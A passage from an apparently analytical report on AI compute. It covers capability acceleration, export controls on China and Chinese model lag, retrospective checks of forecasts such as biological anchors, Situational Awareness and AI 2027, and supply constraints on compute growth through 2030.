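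The two readings are compatible, because a new method can make compute useful where it previously achieved little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, so data on released models can't separate their effects. It found an acceleration on three of four measures, all of which lean towards mathematics and programming. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

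The date of the change is also less certain than the two trend lines suggest. Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups in advance and fitted a line to each. Its earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated the date from the data and reported a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Growth in that analysis rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month with a similar method, but that method also reported a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

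Growth in METR's time horizon, which is how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate, also sped up in 2024, by 40%. This supports the ECI result less than it seems to, because both measures could exaggerate the same change. A point on the ECI, like an IQ point, need not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, and developers train models to do the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

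AI's contribution to research probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration. Popst points out that the acceleration began at least 18 months before coding models could help researchers much. AI may contribute more now. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

### What export controls did to China's compute

Comparisons between companies can't show what would happen if a developer had the same skill but fewer chips. China comes closer to such a test because it has many capable developers and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022.

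The restriction has had gaps and has changed over time. The original rule limited both computing speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, roughly matched the A100 and H100 in computing speed but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. When the US government restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but slightly faster memory. By the roofline rule, such a chip is poor for training but can generate text for long conversations about as fast as an H100.

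Policy then changed several times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that President Trump lifted a ban on the H20 in July 2025, but Chinese companies were then told to stop ordering it. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the much stronger H200, but Chinese companies could order it only months later, and only for certain institutions and uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

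China has received about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to 8–9%, so smuggling probably explains most of the difference. Federal Reserve staff (2026) caution that data on Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

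The gap between individual sites is at least as wide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, in the United States, in early November 2026, and is nearer 5.5% after Colossus 2's latest expansion. Horinger also gets less than half as much computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI expects it to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million.

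Chinese chips have been limited more by quantity than by value for money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B was a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 and cost a third as much. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's.

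### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to count how long each one took to match a model from a US company:

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First US company's model to score as high | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
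| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) release many of their models as open weights, meaning anyone can download the parameters. DeepSeek-R1's one-month lag is exceptional, because OpenAI had only just released the full version of o1 and reasoning took little compute to add. Since mid-2025 the best Chinese models have mostly been three to seven months behind. No Chinese model has held the highest ECI score at any time since March 2023.

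Even a large gap in compute can produce a short lag, so a short lag does less to weaken the case for compute than it might seem. Suppose that algorithms spread immediately and that the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the simple split. A country with a seventh of the compute would then be log 7 ÷ log 15 years behind, or just under nine months. The actual lag is shorter, but not by much.

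Compute is a weaker explanation when comparing individual models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than 1% of Grok 4's total, yet it came out less than three months after Grok 4 and scored only 2 points lower. Part of the explanation is that Grok 4 was an unusually inefficient use of compute, since smaller American models also matched it. The rest is a large gain in efficiency, which could come from DeepSeek's engineers, other developers' models, or both.

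Engineering skill also contributed. DeepSeek-V3 activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek wrote software to work around the H800's slow links. But DeepSeek doesn't stand out in the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, who estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. Their figure for Microsoft was 60 times, but that mostly reflects small models trained on text generated by larger ones, and the calculation leaves out the larger models' compute.

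Distillation could also make Chinese models look more compute-efficient than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission. To the extent that a Chinese model learned this way, its low training compute is misleading, because it leaves out the compute used to train the American models. Distillation would also help explain why Chinese developers follow closely without taking the lead.

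Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal. Neither the national totals nor Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes these chips. Claims of training on Chinese hardware are hard to check. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this and other such claims are plausible.

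Smuggling, renting chips abroad and distillation give Chinese developers more compute, or more of the benefit of compute, than official chip counts suggest, so comparisons based on those counts understate the importance of compute. The revenue gap biases the comparison the other way. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls. They also have less to spend on data and staff, so some of their lag may be due to money rather than chips.

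## Past forecasts from hardware trends, checked against what happened

A forecast built on hardware trends predicts how much compute developers will have and what AI will be able to do with it. Several well-known forecasts came close on compute over one to five years, but forecasters did worse with growth rates that they expected to hold for longer. Predictions about AI's abilities are harder to score because the most important ones are for dates that have not arrived yet.

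### The 2018 trend and the forecasts of its end

In 2018, OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Eight years at that rate would have led to about 800 times as much compute as fivefold annual growth, since (11.5 ÷ 5)⁸ ≈ 800. The 2021 note *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* added later models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

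Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the chart to argue that human-level AI could plausibly arrive soon. Ben Garfinkel replied, in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, that if compute had grown faster than people realised, then a given increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel was right that the growth could not last. But models improved enormously even though compute grew far more slowly than the chart implied, so a given increase in compute produced more progress than his argument suggested.

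Within two months, Carey (2018) questioned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could continue. According to a summary in the 2019 post *On AI and Compute*, Carey argued that the compute used in the largest projects was growing 4 to 12 times faster than the compute a dollar bought, and that developers were covering the difference by spending more. Carey concluded that even a company as large as Google or Amazon could keep this up for at most about two and a half years.

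The 2019 post also forecast a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within five years, even if growth slowed. This much computation is roughly what a human brain performs in 18 years if it does 10¹⁶ operations a second. GPT-4 came out four years later and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The hardware forecast was good, but it was little help in predicting ability, because matching an 18-year-old human also required algorithms as good as the brain's.

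Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, argued in more detail that the trend would end early. They extended the 2018 trend line and priced the compute at what Google charged for its TPUs. On that line, the largest model would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and as much as US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would reach US GDP by May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

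They were right, but growth was so fast that almost any assumptions would have led to the same answer. For example, they estimated that about 35 million accelerators a year were entering data centres, and treated each as equal to an Nvidia A100. Epoch AI's later sales estimates suggest that this supply estimate was dozens of times too high. Yet they calculated that a tenfold error in chip supply would move by only a year the date when one model would need every available chip.

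Their main mistake was to underestimate how much growth would remain after the break. They described a hypothetical model that would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". At the GPU speed they assumed, training it would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three and a half years later, xAI, a private company, used slightly more than that to train Grok 4.

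They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned from building larger models to selling products based on GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. They also worried that developers might be unable to spread training over many more than the 4,480 GPUs used for one of the largest models of the time. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs with hardly any loss of utilisation.

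Lohn and Musser expected progress in AI's abilities to come increasingly from better algorithms, better hardware and models designed for particular applications. Algorithms did improve quickly, but training compute also kept growing, with the record rising about fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Their advice that governments should prioritize talent over computing power was therefore based on a much sharper slowdown than the one that happened.

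### How the biological anchors model works

The most influential forecast from hardware trends came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. *Biological Anchors* recounts that the foundation asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her model treats compute as a key bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about ability with one about a measurable quantity. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, specifically software that would make the economy grow ten times faster.

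Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology, called anchors. One is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, and another is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Three more start from the brain's operations per second. From that rate, Cotra inferred how many parameters a comparable neural network would have, then used results from machine learning to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs.

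These three anchors differ in how much computation each example takes. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word. A model that learns to run a long project might have to work for the equivalent of months before it gets any feedback, so each example takes far more computation. The sixth anchor bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome and also assumes slow feedback. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution, which runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

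The model then needs forecasts of three trends:

- **Price:** the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years.
- **Spending:** the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles about every two years until 2040, when a company might pay $100 billion, and grows more slowly after that.
- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

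Training a transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which:

**spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ compute needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain from better algorithms**

Because the compute requirement is a distribution, the forecast is a probability for each year. Cotra's best guesses gave about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

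A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how strongly the forecast date depends on growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, puts the target about twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. Cotra's long-run rates together increase effective compute about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. At that pace, reaching the target takes 32 years, until 2052, which is about the median of her full model.

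### Recomputing the error

In Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, AI systems gradually take over economic tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, so progress accelerates before AI can do everything. Davidson's central estimate was that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do them all would require 10,000 times more effective compute. According to the 2026 review, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

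The table compares both forecasters' yearly growth factors with the Epoch AI figures used in the later reviews. Davidson's figures come from the model's default settings, and some are approximate. For Epoch AI, the first two rows show growth in the number of chips used for a training run and in the speed of each chip.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
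| Spending on training | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | about 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Length of training runs | left out | left out | 1.5 |
| Training compute | 1.8 | about 2 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | about 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* states that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. This appears to be a mistake, because 3.6 is the later estimate of yearly growth in training compute alone. Cotra's and Davidson's own rates multiply to about 2.4 and 2.5 times a year.

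The review blames the late date mainly on algorithms and considers the forecasts of spending and price impressive. But small differences in yearly rates compound. Over five years, Cotra's errors come to:

**Compute: (3.6 ÷ 1.82)⁵ ≈ 30**

**Algorithms: (3.0 ÷ 1.3)⁵ ≈ 65**

Together they make a shortfall of about 2,000-fold. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, account for a factor of about 8 in the compute error, and more and faster chips account for the remaining factor of 4. The compute error may be larger, because training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and at that rate the error would also be about 65-fold.

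In the simplified version of the model, the errors about algorithms and compute mattered almost equally. Correcting only the algorithms moves the date from 2052 to 2036, correcting only the compute moves it to 2038, and correcting both moves it to 2032.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of six image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test but can't yet do so for a transformative model. Without this adjustment, her algorithmic error would have been about 18-fold instead of 65-fold. The review attributes the rest to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet was an easy problem with few gains left,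 while researchers at the frontier still had many improvements to find.

The five-year comparison is unfair to Cotra in one respect, because her growth rates for spending and price apply from 2025 onwards. Her forecast for 2025 was very accurate. In 2020 she assumed that a 2025 training run would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

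Two errors cancelled out in that forecast. An H100 that costs $25,000 and runs for four years at 40% utilisation performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, five times Cotra's figure. At that price, Grok 4 used about $250 million worth of chips, a quarter of the forecast $1 billion. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less than the listed rents and utilisation had improved. With spending still at $1 billion, this change made the combined forecast worse, implying a training run almost eight times as large as Grok 4's.

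Therefore, only the rate of algorithmic progress has been tested over several years. The slow growth in compute that pushes the model's date towards 2050 was forecast to begin in 2025, and there are too few estimates of individual training runs since then to measure it.

### The revised date

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth-rate figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030. Those figures explain less than the review implies, because by themselves they moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034.

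The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Working forward from there, Crox reduced the estimated compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. This alone moved the date to 2032, a bigger shift than the new growth rates caused. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data.

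The 2030 figure is the average of an aggressive, a central and a conservative scenario, which give dates from 2026 to 2035. The aggressive scenario, which has full automation by the end of 2026, is almost certainly wrong. The other two could still prove right, and so, strictly speaking, could Cotra's original date. The 2026 review calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but this only checks one forecast against others.

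### Objections to the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered the whole method flawed. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a paradigm change that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then. According to the review, no such change had come by 2026 and scaling laws had mostly held, but Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late.

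Whether that reply succeeds depends on how large a change has to be to count as a breakthrough. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen more than twice as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones, though compute growth did not speed up to match. According to the review, there is a kink in the trend around 2024, but it is too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. A critic could call it a small example of what he predicted.

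Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, there will eventually be enough of it for almost any method, even a simulation of evolution. According to the review, this is one background assumption among many, and the model is still useful for calculating a date. Price also turned out to be one of Cotra's better inputs. But Nostalgebraist's additional criticism, that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers, proved more important than the main one.

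*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* rightly objected that the three trends were single numbers, so the final distribution left out any uncertainty about them. The same post predicted that prices would halve only every three to four years, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. So far the opposite has happened, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years since 2023. One commenter made two points that have held up well. Wider uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, and specialised chips and shorter number formats could make the price of AI computing fall faster than that of computing in general.

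### What superforecasters expected

Cotra's inputs look much better when compared with the forecasts of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included 80 of them. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their median answers with Cotra's numbers, though only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

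| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

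Hadshar used a single doubling time of 2.5 years for Cotra's spending forecast over the whole period after 2025. GPT-4 passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 less than five months after the tournament closed. Cotra's forecast of a billion dollars was too high, but her error on spending growth was much smaller than the superforecasters' error.

Many superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Cotra instead asked what a company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model, and looked at the cash and stock-market value of the largest technology companies. Companies did prove willing to spend on that scale.

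The superforecasters did better on algorithms, although their question covered only image classification up to 2030. The price comparison is also inexact, because they forecast the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and improvements specific to AI.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Most of the difference comes from their inputs for spending and price. In their direct forecast, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at only 3.75%. The model gives about 35% with their inputs, so they evidently rejected its assumptions as well as its numbers. The 2070 forecast can't be checked yet, but the spending forecast behind it has already proved wrong.

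### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay that extended trends in compute and algorithms to 2027. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. He also expected gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful, such as step-by-step reasoning and access to tools. He argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

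The hardware predictions have been accurate. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted growth gives 2.0 × 10²⁶ by February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used somewhat more compute than predicted. Aschenbrenner also expected the largest cluster to grow from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about a million in 2026, drawing one gigawatt. Colossus 2 had passed both figures by late November 2026, although nobody has disclosed a training run that used the whole site.

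*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's predictions in mid-2026. It judged that growth in effective compute was on track, based partly on an earlier audit by Nathan Delisle, and that investment was ahead of the forecast. It also judged that the prediction that models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 was on track, citing GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on a test of that work. It left the prediction of human-level AI by 2027 open because no model had yet shown that it could carry out research from start to finish on its own.

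The scorecard's author disclosed an interest in it, since the author runs a website that keeps the grades up to date and wants people to visit it. Anthropic's model Claude also did much of the research and drafting, even though Anthropic's models and revenue are part of the evidence. Not all the grades are generous, though. The scorecard marks the prediction that open models would fall far behind as plainly wrong, and treats revenue as a shortfall.

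Revenue has since come closer to the forecast. Aschenbrenner projected that a leading company would reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. By the end of July, Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reportedly reached $65 billion, and OpenAI's later passed $40 billion. Combined, the two rates roughly match what he projected for one company.

### AI 2027

"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Its hardware numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimated that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year, with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on production. Together, these gains would increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25-fold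 a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million delivered, 12–16 million running |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
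| Largest training run finished by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) |
| Largest training run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

The forecasts of total compute and spending were close. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock will end the year at about 53 million H100-equivalents, above the 40 million that Dean expected. But the largest known training runs were only about a third to an eighth of the forecast size. Dean had assumed that a leading company would devote 40% of its compute to training runs, far more than any single large run has used.

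The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about $20 billion compared with a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a prominent test made up of real programming problems, the best model had scored 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with a forecast of 85%. The estimated speed-up of AI research from AI itself was also behind the forecast.

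The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned compute. The graders instead averaged within each category first, which lowered their own score. They reasoned that most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve, not how much compute there will be.

METR's time horizons are harder to grade because the result depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the project's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The graders wrote the scenario themselves, so readers have reason to prefer the published graph as the standard. The project also rated most of its qualitative predictions as on pace, but grading those takes more interpretation.

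Around the start of 2025, 421 survey participants predicted AI scores on several benchmarks for the end of the year. The survey provides a comparison from outside the AI Futures Project, although the project helped write up the results with Epoch AI. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved). It was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved) and too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% achieved). Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

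Cotra came third in that survey. Participants who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over a single year could not show which group was right about the longer term.

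## Projections to 2030: limits on supply and their effect on capability dates

Developers can keep multiplying their compute only while factories, power companies, builders and lenders keep up. Sites already under construction give a fairly good picture of supply until early 2028. After that, supply depends mostly on money, since no physical limit looks tight enough to stop growth before 2030. It is harder to estimate how much a slowdown would delay new AI capabilities. In one published model, progress slows in proportion to compute, but it leaves out research done by AI, which now seems to matter a great deal.

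### Packaging and memory

Dean's 2025 forecast assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit growth in chip area to 1.65-fold a year. If chips also become 1.35 times as efficient each year, 2.5-fold annual growth in sales of computing power requires about 1.85 times as much packaged silicon each year. Factories therefore seem to have slightly exceeded the limit Dean assumed.

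Memory may limit supply more than processor manufacturing does. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a short summary of the analyst Patel's views, describes an "enormous incoming memory crunch" that is more serious than any shortage of processors or power. A memory shortage reduces the number of finished chips even if TSMC can make enough processors.

Developers can partly get around a memory shortage by using smaller or more efficient models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *The finances of AI* that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. This helps inference much more than training, because a large training run needs a certain number of operations, which take longer on fewer chips.

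### Power and construction time

Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of power a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw about that much in total, including cooling, so one year's additions would be enough to double their combined power use. On these figures, power should not limit growth over the next two years, although a local shortage can still delay a particular site.

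Power would become a problem later if the leading developers kept their recent pace. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If its computing power grew fourfold a year and computing per watt rose 1.4-fold, its electricity demand would grow 2.9-fold a year and reach about 360 GW at the end of 2030. McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects 156 GW for all data centres that year.

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Although that is quick for an industrial site that uses so much power, a company that quadruples its compute every year has to commit to sixteen times its present capacity before it knows whether customers will pay for four times as much. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that, for this reason, lengthening lead times would slow compute growth.

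Long construction times also make the near future easier to forecast. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a schedule on which four sites would reach about a million H100-equivalents between July and mid-November:

| Site | Expected size and date | Size in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million, July | 1.475 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million, October | under 0.82 million |
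| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million, November | 1.02 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million, November | under 0.82 million |

Neither Prometheus nor Cedar Rapids is among the top three sites in Epoch AI's database, which gives the upper limits for both. Each had either slipped by some months or turned out smaller than Epoch AI had estimated. But Colossus 2 grew a third larger than expected, so the record for a single site was ahead of schedule even though half the forecasts for individual sites were too optimistic.

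On the same schedule, Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. If Hyperion is then the largest site, the record will have grown about 2.3-fold a year from its present level, compared with 3.3-fold a year since 2024. SpaceXAI or another company could still expand an existing site faster than planned, but a site that nobody has started could hardly open at that scale before late 2028.

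### Capital expenditure and borrowing

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for data centres from what their businesses earned. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

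The best evidence that lenders will fill the gap is the financing of Anthropic's buildout. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to this buildout, which Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for 1.43 GW of data centres at five sites.

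Anthropic's lease payments repay the TPU debt. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise accounts for at most the 2.75-percentage-point difference between the two rates. That is a fairly small premium for lending to a young company without a long record of stable income. Google gives similar support to the data-centre loans.

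Under these contracts, a gigawatt costs up to $34.5 billion for chips and about $10.6 billion for buildings, or some $45 billion in total. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated the cost per gigawatt at up to $50 billion. Broadcom and its partners describe the first deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 GW through 2028, which would cost about $900 billion at $45 billion per gigawatt.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from three cloud companies, describes capital rather than compute as the emerging bottleneck. The two views are easier to reconcile if they apply to different years. Lenders have shown they will provide $50 billion when a strong supplier guarantees most of it. But Broadcom's reported maximum loss on the first deal is $29 billion, and guaranteeing 20 GW on the same terms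 could expose it to nearly $600 billion. Nobody has shown that Broadcom would accept that risk, or that lenders would lend without the guarantee.

### The nine-month limit

Developers have also raised training compute by running their chips for longer, but this source of growth is close to its end. A developer that must release a model on a given date can train for an extra month only by starting a month earlier, with older chips and older methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate *g* (the yearly rise in the natural logarithm), then a run of length *T* produces effective compute in proportion to *T* × e^(−*gT*). This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ *g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and compute per dollar 1.35-fold:

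**T = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months**

Epoch AI estimates the limit on the length of a training run with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run lengths keep growing at their recent rate, they should reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of the calculation because a developer can, with some engineering effort, add new chips in the middle of a run.

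If training runs stop getting longer, a developer that wants training compute to grow fivefold a year has to increase the computing power used for the run fivefold each year instead of 3.6-fold. Computing power at the largest single site has never grown that fast for long, so the developer would have to spread the run over several sites or accept slower growth.

Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit on the length of a training run. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, twice the usual rate on a logarithmic scale, the best length would fall to 4.8 months. Runs might then have to get shorter, and each would use less compute unless the developer added chips.

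### Running out of headroom

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* works through an example in which the two companies hold 20% of the world's compute, close to their actual share at the end of 2025. Their compute then grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold:

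**Share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t***

The companies' share of compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon afterwards they would have no more compute to take from other users, and growth in their compute would have to slow to the industry's rate.

The date depends heavily on how much faster the two companies' stock grows than the world's. If theirs grows fourfold a year and the world's 2.5-fold, they reach 80% in three years. If theirs grows threefold and the world's still grows 2.5-fold, it takes seven and a half years. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the two companies already held between 38% and about half of the running total at the end of 2025. If the five companies' stock grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, they would run out of headroom sooner than the two alone, between 2028 and early 2029.

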